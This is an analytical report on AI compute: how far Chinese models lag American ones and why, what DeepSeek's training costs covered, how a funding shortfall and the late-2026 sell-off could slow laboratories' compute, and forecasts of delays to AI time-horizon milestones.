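| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | April 2026 | no estimate | 149.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | April 2026 | no estimate | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | no estimate | 158.2 |

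GPT-5 took about 14 times as much training compute as Qwen3-235B, which came out two weeks earlier. That ratio relies on Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch calls speculative. Epoch's other estimate, that GPT-5 used a fifth of Grok 4's compute, would make the ratio 21.

### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek, a laboratory that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024. Its technical report put the cost of training at $5.576 million, which many commentators took as proof that frontier AI could be cheap. The figure is 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, training the model to handle longer texts 119,000, and post-training 5,000.

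The number of hours is believable. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Doing that in 2.788 million hours requires utilisation of about a third, which is near the top of the range Denain and Wu assume for this chip.

DeepSeek's report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes staff, data and the purchase of the 2,048 chips. If final runs made up 9.6 to 22.6 per cent of DeepSeek's research compute, as they did at the three laboratories in Denain and Wu's comparison, the compute needed to develop V3 cost $25 million to $58 million. At the $40,000 per chip used in the earlier example, the hardware would have cost about $80 million.

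Other low figures are similarly incomplete. DeepSeek later gave $294,000 as the cost of training its reasoning model R1, but that covers only the extra training on top of V3. Semafor reported that a Moonshot model cost $4.6 million to train, but Moonshot's staff said on Reddit that this was not an official number and that research and experiments made up a major part of the cost.

DeepSeek still saved on V3's final training run. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released six months before V3, took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eight times as much as V3. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. DeepSeek therefore trained a comparable model for several times less. Some commentators reported hundredfold savings because they compared one training run with an American company's whole budget.

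### How far behind the models are

Estimates of the lag run from about three months to eight in recent comparisons:

| Comparison | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open models against closed, before 2026 | Epoch AI, on the ECI | 3 months, 7 points |
| Open models against closed, since January 2026 | Epoch AI, on the ECI | 4 months, 8 points |
| Chinese models against American, since 2023 | Epoch AI, on the ECI | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
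| Chinese open models against closed, 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro against the American frontier, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 months |

The first three rows come from separate Epoch AI analyses of open models, open models since January, and Chinese models. NDTV reports the estimate by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The institute had put the gap at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The estimate by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is from CAISI (2026).

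Comparing open models with closed ones is different from comparing China with the United States, since some American models are open, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. But the best open models in Epoch's table for early 2026 were Chinese, so the two comparisons have recently measured nearly the same thing. The seven-month average is longer partly because it goes back to 2023, when the gap reached 14 months.

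Estimates of how far Chinese models lag the US frontier depend as much on the method as on the models chosen. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, it scored above GPT-5, then eight months old, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, comparing a model with the next one above it underestimates the lag, and comparing it with the next one below overestimates it. The alternative is to fit a trend line to each group of models. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year, so a gap of 8 points equals about seven months of progress, although Epoch's own count is four months.

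CAISI based its result on nine benchmarks in five areas, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, according to Hong. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) reports that CAISI also found the model cheaper to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, is the best evidence that the gap has almost closed. On Arena, where people vote between models' answers, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40 per cent less. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested its hacking skills and found them well below those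 of the newest American models. So Kimi K3 could match the best models at one kind of work while being many months behind at another.

### What the laboratories say limits them

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for his company and that money never had been. He guessed that the best Chinese laboratories needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same results, because weaker model designs and training methods doubled the amount they needed and learning less from their data doubled it again.

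DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that the model has less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. The company planned to close that gap with more pre-training. This fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that scores on knowledge tests depend more on model size than scores on mathematics tests do.

Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that compute for experiments was in short supply. He said OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to research on its next generation of models, while serving customers took up most of Alibaba's. He saw a 20 per cent chance or less that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American laboratories within three to five years. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai as saying that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening".

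All these people would benefit if investors or officials helped them get more chips, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. But they would also gain from claiming to have caught up, and DeepSeek's admission about V3.2 concerned a product it was trying to sell.

### From months to compute

The lag in months can be converted into a gap in compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year. A model that lags by some number of months then has the effective compute of an older frontier model:

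ratio of effective compute = 15^(months of lag ÷ 12)

If Chinese and American laboratories had equally good methods on any given day, this ratio would equal the gap in their training compute. If the real gap in training compute is larger, the Chinese laboratories are getting more out of each FLOP. The table repeats the calculation for the faster rates of algorithmic progress from the statistical studies:

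| Lag | Algorithms 3× a year | Algorithms 6× a year | Algorithms 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5× | 3.1× | 3.7× |
| 7 months | 4.9× | 7.3× | 9.8× |
| 8 months | 6.1× | 9.7× | 13.6× |

If algorithms improve threefold a year, a tenfold shortage of compute should put a laboratory about ten months behind. Chinese models have usually lagged by less. A four-month lag would mean they get four times as much from each FLOP as American models, and a seven-month lag would mean they get twice as much. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, a tenfold shortage would produce a lag of almost exactly seven months, so Chinese models with that lag would be getting about as much from each FLOP as American ones.

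The 8-point gap in ECI gives a similar answer without any assumption about yearly growth. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 9.2 points, the gap corresponds to a 7.4-fold difference in compute. If it adds 15 points, the difference is 3.4-fold. With a tenfold shortage of compute, Chinese laboratories would therefore be 1.4 to 2.9 times as efficient.

Comparisons of individual models suggest a larger advantage. GPT-5 used 14 times as much training compute as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which should be worth at least 10 points, but it scored only 4 points higher. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a useful control because it took about the same compute as Qwen3-235B. It scored 9 points below GPT-5, close to what the difference in compute predicts, and 5 points below Qwen3-235B. At 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, OpenAI would have needed about 3.5 times as much compute to match Qwen3-235B. However,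 the error margins of those two models' scores overlap, and OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to be cheap to run.

DeepSeek's models are also a rare example of progress with nearly constant training compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1, released in January 2025, took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 139.3. V3.2, released ten months later, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ and scored 144.6 in the same edition of the index. The gain is about 6 points a year, less than half the frontier's 14 and close to the 7 attributed to better methods in the *Rosetta Stone* split. This evidence comes from only one laboratory, the error margins are several points, and DeepSeek could learn from newer American models throughout.

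### Other sources of compute and ideas

Some of the apparent efficiency may come from chips or ideas that the comparison overlooks.

Chinese companies could stockpile chips before each rule took effect. A growing laboratory soon needs far more chips than it stockpiled, but the stockpile is still enough for training runs as small as the recent Chinese ones. At 25% utilisation, 10,000 H800s could do all of Kimi K2.5's training in 27 days. A stockpile from 2023 helps explain how the controls could leave final training runs unaffected while experiments and customers competed for the remaining chips.

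Smuggling also eased the shortage, though nobody knows by how much. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled. Trade statistics suggest that the total is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the true figure is near the top of Epoch AI's range, the national gap in computing power is smaller than it looks, and a smaller efficiency advantage would explain the Chinese laboratories' results.

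Counting only the chips inside China could understate the compute available to Chinese laboratories, because they can also rent it abroad. Leading Chinese laboratories had access to Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell chips outside the country, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*, which relays a TechCrunch report. This does not affect the figures for MiniMax, because it rents all its research compute and counts the rent as spending. The 35-fold gap between its spending and OpenAI's therefore remains, although a dollar may have bought MiniMax more or less compute than it bought OpenAI.

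Domestic chips explain very little so far, because they are already counted in China's 10 per cent share and Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's.

A more serious problem is distillation, because it lets one group in the experiment benefit directly from the other's compute. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Denain and Wu report that, according to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges. Those exchanges could have produced around 100 billion tokens of training data, according to Epoch AI. About 4 billion tokens were enough to pass on much of R1's ability to smaller models.

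DeepSeek tested distillation by training an Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters on R1's outputs. The model kept 95 per cent of R1's score on a mathematics benchmark but only 69 per cent on GPQA, the set of science questions. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. It also notes that a laboratory usually has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to achieve strong reasoning in many settings.

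A several-fold saving could account for the whole Chinese advantage calculated above. Kimi K3's uneven results fit this explanation. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and it sees the model's weak hacking results as support for the charge. A student model can copy only the skills its teacher displays, and American companies block many requests for help with hacking. But Moonshot may instead have trained the model less on hacking.

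Published research also helps followers. Some laboratories that followed OpenAI with their own reasoning models used much less compute to build them. MiniMax spent a larger share of its budget on final runs than OpenAI did, which could mean that it skipped experiments others had already paid for, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu also note that MiniMax's share falls to 12 per cent without its video models. American laboratories can likewise learn from DeepSeek's papers.

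The controls may not have had their full effect yet, because Chinese companies could buy H800s until late 2023 and H20s until April 2025, and a data centre takes about two years to build. If so, the gap should now be growing, as Tang Jie thought, but the evidence is mixed. Epoch's estimate of the lag for open models rose from three months to four, while UK AISI's estimate fell from 6–10 months to 4–7.

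Finally, developers may tune their models for well-known benchmarks, and distilled models are especially prone to this, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a new benchmark that tests reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, compared with four months on the ECI. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is also longer than Epoch's average. If the true lag is seven or eight months, the Chinese advantage in efficiency shrinks to less than twofold or disappears, depending on the rate of algorithmic progress.

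### Ideas or a head start from others

Chip scarcity may have pushed Chinese researchers to find ideas that replaced chips. The DeepSeek-V3 report supports this explanation. Because H800s exchange data slowly, DeepSeek's engineers limited how many machines each token's calculations could involve and reserved part of every chip for communication. They also used 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process, for much of the arithmetic, and compressed the data the model keeps in memory. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) and Kyle Chan's congressional testimony (2026) both describe limited compute as a reason for the Chinese focus on efficiency. Kimi K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher with about a ninetieth of the training compute. No plausible rate of general progress can explain that difference, though xAI's run was unusually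 inefficient.

The other reading is that followers can save compute in ways that leaders cannot. SemiAnalysis describes a repeating cycle in which a frontier laboratory moves ahead with something new, then others work out how it did so and close the gap. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led the ECI since 2023 was American. If ideas could fully replace compute, at least one of several talented Chinese laboratories would probably have taken the lead by now. Instead, they have repeatedly matched a level that an American company reached first.

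The second reading fits more of the evidence. It explains why the lag has persisted through several changes of method, why it is longer on unfamiliar tests, and why researchers with an international reputation for efficiency still ask for more chips. DeepSeek's engineering was real, but it produced at most a severalfold saving. Much of that saving could have come from distilling better models, and a laboratory at the frontier has no better model to copy.

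Chinese laboratories have nevertheless stayed about the same distance behind their rivals, with perhaps a tenth of the compute. They could do this without being more efficient, because a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute stays the same number of months behind if its compute grows just as fast. The November 2026 rule may provide a stricter test, by showing what happens when compute stops growing. Its limit without a licence is about 750 H100s in a foreign data centre, and a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's would take a year on that many.

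## How a funding shortfall would reach the laboratories' compute

A fall in investment first slows the growth of a laboratory's research compute, because most of the money pays for adding chips and the installed ones keep running. Compute shrinks only if the shortfall is deep or long.

### Installed chips and new ones

According to Epoch AI, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, so about 13 million were sold during 2025. The table projects the stock of chips forward, assuming that chips' price-performance keeps rising 1.49× a year and that no chips wear out.

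| Spending on AI chips | Stock after one year | Stock after two years | Loss against the trend after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the trend (new compute grows 2.5× a year) | 53 million | 137 million | none |
| Stays flat | 40 million | 69 million | 49% |
| Halves, then stays flat | 30 million | 45 million | 67% |
| Stops | 20 million | 20 million | 85% |

If spending halved, the world would still have 50 per cent more compute after a year. But compute would fall further below the trend each year, because each year's missing chips would add to the shortfall from earlier years.

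A laboratory that rents its chips has to keep paying for them, or they go to another customer. A data centre costs far less to run than to build, so the owner of a finished site would do better to lower the rent than to shut the site down.

### Orders and construction

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated how long investments of different sizes take to deliver compute:

| Main constraint | Laboratory's investment in compute | Lead time |
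|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

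Each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to lead times. Edelman and Ho expect this to slow spending even without a crisis, because investors who are unsure of returns prefer to see how each expansion pays off before funding the next. On the trend they observed, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030, and longer lead times would delay that to about 2035. They accept that the effect could be half as large.

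So far, spending has not slowed in this way. In Edelman and Ho's trend, OpenAI's compute grew 2.2× a year, but the company later planned to triple its compute spending in 2026. Some construction is also ahead of their forecast. They expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to hold the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

Long construction times delay both the effects of a shortfall and the recovery from it. A data centre due to open in early 2027 is mostly built, so a company that runs short of money now will tend to cancel capacity meant for 2028 or later. Once funding recovers, the replacement takes as long to build. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) cites an estimate by UBS, a bank, that construction pauses could put at risk about 30 per cent of the American capacity expected in 2028. UBS was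 assessing the effects of the Democrats' victory in November's midterm elections, which investors expect to bring tighter rules on data centres.

Developers were already cancelling data center projects. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that they halted an estimated $64 billion of planned investment in the third quarter of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of $85 billion in cancelled projects over the three years to June, though the two counts may use different definitions.

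Companies can cut spending because of delays rather than a lack of money. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because data centres run by its neocloud suppliers were late, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). Neoclouds specialise in renting out AI chips. Memory for AI systems is almost sold out for 2027 and 2028, and a grid connection can take years in northern Virginia. If companies have more money than they can turn into data centres, a mild funding shortfall may reduce their compute only slightly.

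### Who pays

Most of the building is done by large technology companies, which pay for it from their profits and, increasingly, with debt. OpenAI and Anthropic pay them rent, using money from customers and investors. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) gives these plans for capital spending:

| Company | Planned capital spending |
|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion |
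| Alphabet (Google) | $195 billion to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion to $190 billion (estimate) |
| Meta | $135 billion to $145 billion |
| Oracle | $90 billion to $95 billion |

Oracle's figure is for its 2027 financial year, and the others are for 2026. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) puts the total for the first four at $720 billion to $740 billion.

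Together, the five companies now spend more on these plans than their operations bring in. In their latest quarter, their capital spending was $230.4 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier and $31.8 billion more than the cash from their operations, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only Microsoft's operations brought in enough to cover its spending.

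The credit-rating agency Moody's expects the same five companies and CoreWeave, a neocloud, to spend more than $800 billion in 2026 and possibly over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026). Moody's adds that higher borrowing costs could eventually limit spending, especially at companies with weaker finances. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce forecasts more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, but this forecast covers nine companies, four of them Chinese, and predates November's fall in share prices.

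The companies cannot easily cancel all their planned spending. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion in future payments, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*. About $1.3 trillion is for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases, not all of them related to AI. Some of Meta's data-centre leases run for up to 30 years. These contracts protect the supply of compute for a while, but they leave a company with less cash to spend elsewhere if its income falls.

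OpenAI depends more on outside money. In February 2026 it told investors to expect a compute bill of about $600 billion, and by July the figure was $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Its projected cash burn (spending minus income) nevertheless fell to $278 billion. That figure covers 2026 to 2030, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. OpenAI was therefore counting on customers to pay for much of the extra compute.

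Later figures were worse in the short term. OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which cites The Information. Its original forecast for 2026 was $25 billion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) reports that earlier forecast and says that OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $15 billion.

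That round is small next to the more than $100 billion that OpenAI held at the end of September. Even if all of 2026's cash burn came in the last quarter, the reserve would cover both that and 2027's. But the 2027 forecast depends on revenue tripling to $105 billion. If revenue only doubled to $70 billion and spending stayed the same, OpenAI would burn $75 billion in 2027 and use up most of its reserve.

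Anthropic is less exposed to a funding shortfall. It raised $91 billion when it listed its shares in November, though it has acknowledged that it may still need to borrow, according to AFP's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). Its operations also brought in about $2.6 billion of cash in the third quarter.

### The sell-off since October

AI companies' shares have fallen sharply since the technology-heavy Nasdaq composite index reached a record on 6 October. By 25 November, the Nasdaq-100 had briefly dropped 20 per cent below its peak, and Anthropic's shares had traded 11 per cent below their offering price, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026).

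Credit markets matter more for construction, and they have worsened too. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18 per cent, which suggests what new borrowing would cost it. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that the price of insurance against default reached record highs for Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes AI servers, said its finance arm had not lent to neoclouds. That drew attention to companies such as Nebius, which plans to spend $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027 and lost about half its market value in a month, according to International Business Times' *Nebius Stock Plunges 11% Toward 52-Week Low* (2026).

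The largest companies had mostly kept to their plans. But in a November survey by Bank of America, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one big cloud company to announce a cut within six months. Customers seemed more confident. None of the 180 senior technology executives whom PYMNTS surveyed planned to reduce their AI budgets, though they answered between May and July, before the sell-off.

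### How much spending a profit-seeking company could justify

A company might also slow its spending because training bigger models is no longer profitable. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, May 2026) models a company with no competitors that chooses how large a model to train and on how much text. A better model lets the company charge more per token, but it costs more to train and run.

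The maximum growth rate of profit-maximising spending on training depends on how quickly customers' willingness to pay levels off as models improve. The limit is 4.11× a year if willingness to pay rises with the logarithm of quality, which is the default assumption, and 7.59× if it rises in proportion to quality. Hao and Merrill compare these limits with the fivefold yearly growth in training compute and conclude that companies are expanding too fast under the default assumption, though not under the most generous one.

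However, the model's limits are on growth in spending, while the fivefold figure is for growth in FLOP. Epoch AI's figure for growth in training costs, 3.5× a year, is below even the default limit. The model therefore doesn't show that training budgets have grown too fast. It doesn't show that the growth was profitable either, because the limits are only upper bounds.

In the model, if chips stopped getting cheaper, the limits would fall to between 3× and 4.66× a year, and training compute could keep growing fivefold a year only if spending did too. If companies ran out of new text to train on, cheaper chips would reduce the most profitable training budget. The model leaves out competition and AI that speeds up its own development, either of which could change these results.

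### What could soften a shortfall

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories at Google and Meta together had less than half. If construction slowed, these laboratories could outbid other users for existing chips.

Outbidding other users for chips would not help the laboratories for long. Even if the five laboratories took over every chip in the world, their compute would only slightly more than double, and OpenAI's had been doubling every six months. The leaders' share has probably risen since then, which leaves less to take. Outbidding others also requires money, so it would help more in a construction slowdown than in a shortage of funds at the laboratories.

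A laboratory can also move chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between these uses in 2025, so moving a fifth of the customers' half would have raised research compute by about 20 per cent. The laboratory would lose sales or provide slower service, which would do the most harm when it is short of cash.

Within research, a laboratory can keep its largest training runs growing by cutting experiments. If final runs take a tenth of research compute, they could grow tenfold without new chips, enough to sustain fivefold yearly growth for about 17 months. Epoch AI similarly expects that reallocating compute could sustain the growth of training runs for one or two years. Once the runs used all the research compute, the laboratory would have none left to test new methods.

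Lower chip rents would help laboratories that still have money. Renting a chip for an hour cost about 30 per cent more in May 2026 than at the start of the year, so rents could fall if demand weakens. A laboratory whose budget fell by 30 per cent could still rent the same amount of compute if rents also fell by 30 per cent. Laboratories with long contracts would benefit less, because they have to keep paying the price they already agreed.

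### What could deepen it

When borrowing costs more, a given income supports less compute. A company that borrowed the full $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre would pay $3.0 billion a year in interest at 8 per cent and $6.8 billion at 18 per cent. At the higher rate, it would have to charge laboratories more or build less.

Cancelled orders then spread the damage to suppliers. *Wall Street Journal* (Fakti.bg, 2026) describes a possible vicious circle in which falling shares make it harder to raise money, companies postpone data centres, and chipmakers and power companies lose income and invest less. If chipmakers put off new factories, chip supply could stay tight for years after demand recovers. The European Central Bank, quoted by AFP, warns that mutual commitments and shared ownership tie AI companies together. One company's trouble can therefore weaken its suppliers, customers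 and investors at once.

Falling share prices can also drive away staff, because researchers receive part of their pay in shares. A laboratory could offer them more cash to stay, but that would leave less money for compute. If they left, the laboratory would probably develop fewer new methods with the compute it still had.

Lost revenue may amplify a funding shortfall more than anything else. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, better AI brings in more money, which pays for more compute and data to improve AI further. The extra money can improve AI directly, through larger training runs, or indirectly, through experiments and AI researchers that find better algorithms.

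The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities. If 1 per cent more compute eventually brings in 0.5 per cent more revenue, and compute rises in proportion to revenue, the product is 0.5. Acceleration becomes self-sustaining if the strengths of all the loops, including the one in which AI improves its own algorithms, add up to more than 1. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the version that includes money, but earlier figures allow a rough calculation for training compute alone.

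AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, while the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year. If the rise in capability caused all of the revenue growth, and ten times the compute adds 15 ECI points, then ten times the compute raises revenue 3.2-fold. This makes revenue proportional to compute raised to the power 0.51. Now suppose that more expensive credit means each dollar of revenue supports 20 per cent less compute. That loss lowers the ECI frontier by 1.5 points and revenue by 11 per cent, which reduces compute by another 11 per cent, and so on. Compute eventually settles 37 per cent below the level it would otherwise have reached.

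| Revenue growth for 14 ECI points | ECI points per tenfold increase in compute | Product of elasticities | Eventual loss of compute from an initial 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9.2 | 0.31 | 28% |
| 3× | 15 | 0.51 | 37% |
| 10× (Anthropic in 2025) | 9.2 | 0.66 | 48% |
| 10× (Anthropic in 2025) | 15 | 1.07 | keeps growing |

The rows for Anthropic almost certainly overstate the effect. Anthropic's revenue rose tenfold in 2025, but some of that came from customers adopting models that already existed or switching from rivals. If every laboratory had less compute, customers would have no better model to switch to, and revenue would fall less. Even the threefold rows are calculated as if improved capability caused all the growth in sales.

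The loop could also run faster than the table suggests. Cunningham and colleagues point out that laboratories' budgets have depended more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. Revenue takes time to respond to a weaker model, but expectations can change within days. Anthropic's recent cash flow suggests that at least one laboratory is becoming less dependent on those expectations.

### Three kinds of shortfall

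A forecast of delay has to specify how far spending falls and for how long. Three cases cover most of the possibilities:

- **Slower growth:** spending on AI compute rises every year, but by less than the forecast assumes.
- **Flat spending:** companies spend the same number of dollars each year, and compute grows only because chips get cheaper.
- **An outright cut in research compute:** laboratories have fewer FLOP for training and experiments than they had before, whatever happens to the world's total.

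The table applies them to a laboratory that starts with 100 units of research compute and rents all of it. It assumes that rents fall as fast as chips' price-performance improves. On the planned path, compute grows fourfold a year, about as fast as OpenAI's total compute grew in 2024 and 2025. In the slower case, spending rises by 25 per cent a year, roughly the increase from $800 billion to $1 trillion in the Moody's forecast.

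| Case | Research compute after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 400 | 1,600 |
| Slower growth | 186 | 347 |
| Flat spending | 149 | 222 |
| Spending halves, then stays flat | 75 | 111 |

A laboratory in this position would lose research compute only if it cut its research budget by more than a third in one year. If it halved that budget once, cheaper chips would bring research compute back above its starting level within two years, though by then the planned level would be 14 times higher. If compute rental prices stayed high or were fixed by contract, a much smaller budget cut would reduce research compute immediately.

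## Forecast delays if compute growth slows

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by international experts, AI companies might cut their investment sharply if it doesn't bring in revenue. Compute would then grow more slowly, and further gains would depend more on better algorithms, which also take compute to find. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much slower compute growth would delay longer time horizons.

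### Why time horizon might follow compute

The forecast starts from the assumption that time horizon depends only on effective compute:

time horizon = F(A × C)

A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and F can be any smooth function. If ε is the elasticity of time horizon to training compute, then:

growth of time horizon = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

Growth here is measured on a logarithmic scale, so halving a growth rate of fourfold a year gives twofold a year, which is one doubling a year instead of two.

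The next step uses the ideas-production equation, with experimental compute, E, as the only input to research. If E grows steadily, algorithmic progress eventually settles at a steady rate too:

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

As before, λ measures how strongly progress responds to research effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If A grew faster than this rate, the growing difficulty of finding ideas would outpace the gains from extra experiments, and progress would slow until the two effects balanced.

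Suppose laboratories keep dividing their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. C and E then both grow as fast as research compute, and the two equations combine into one:

growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute

The growth rate of time horizon is proportional to that of compute only if ε stays the same as models improve. Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε has been constant because time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model could happen only if ε did not change. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of research compute also halves the growth rate of time horizon. A horizon that had doubled every seven months would then double every 14.

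For OpenAI, the two growth rates were nearly equal, so a 1 per cent increase in research compute went with roughly a 1 per cent increase in time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues separately found an ε of 0.454 by comparing models within two families, and Ho and Whitfill estimated λ ÷ β at about 0.95 for OpenAI. Together these estimates imply a similar increase of 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.89 per cent.

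The result changes little if researchers' labour is included as a second input. Whitfill and colleagues tried giving labour a weight of 0.67 in research and experimental compute 0.33, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× a year. Halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50, because training runs and part of the research still depend on compute. If a shortage of money also slowed hiring, the reduction would again be close to 50 per cent.

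The assumption that algorithmic progress depends on compute matters much more. Steady past trends can't confirm it, because they would also fit a world in which algorithms improve at a constant rate whatever happens to compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate from their model that algorithmic progress was 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold. If that progress were independent of compute, and training compute had been growing fourfold a year, halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizon by only about 26 per cent.

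### Delays on OpenAI's 2025 spending plan

To turn the rule into dates, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, using its nonprofit tax filings and data from Epoch AI. They converted dollars into FLOP by reversing the method Cottier and colleagues used to price training runs. To do this, they had to guess at OpenAI's chips, their utilisation and their prices.

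The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumes that spending then keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate. It also assumes that the FLOP a dollar buys will keep growing at the 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and then slows.

| Time horizon | Success rate | Delay compared with the trend |
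|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |
| One week, if returns to compute flatten | 50% | 7 years |

The 2029 date for the one-month horizon agrees with METR's own calculation in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). That calculation starts from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. Reaching one month takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling.

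Longer horizons slip more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins:

delay = time still needed on the trend when growth slows × (old growth rate ÷ new growth rate − 1)

Suppose compute growth halves two years from now. A milestone that is three years away on the current trend will then still need one year of progress at the old pace. That progress will take two years at the new pace, so the milestone will arrive a year late. A milestone five years away will arrive three years late.

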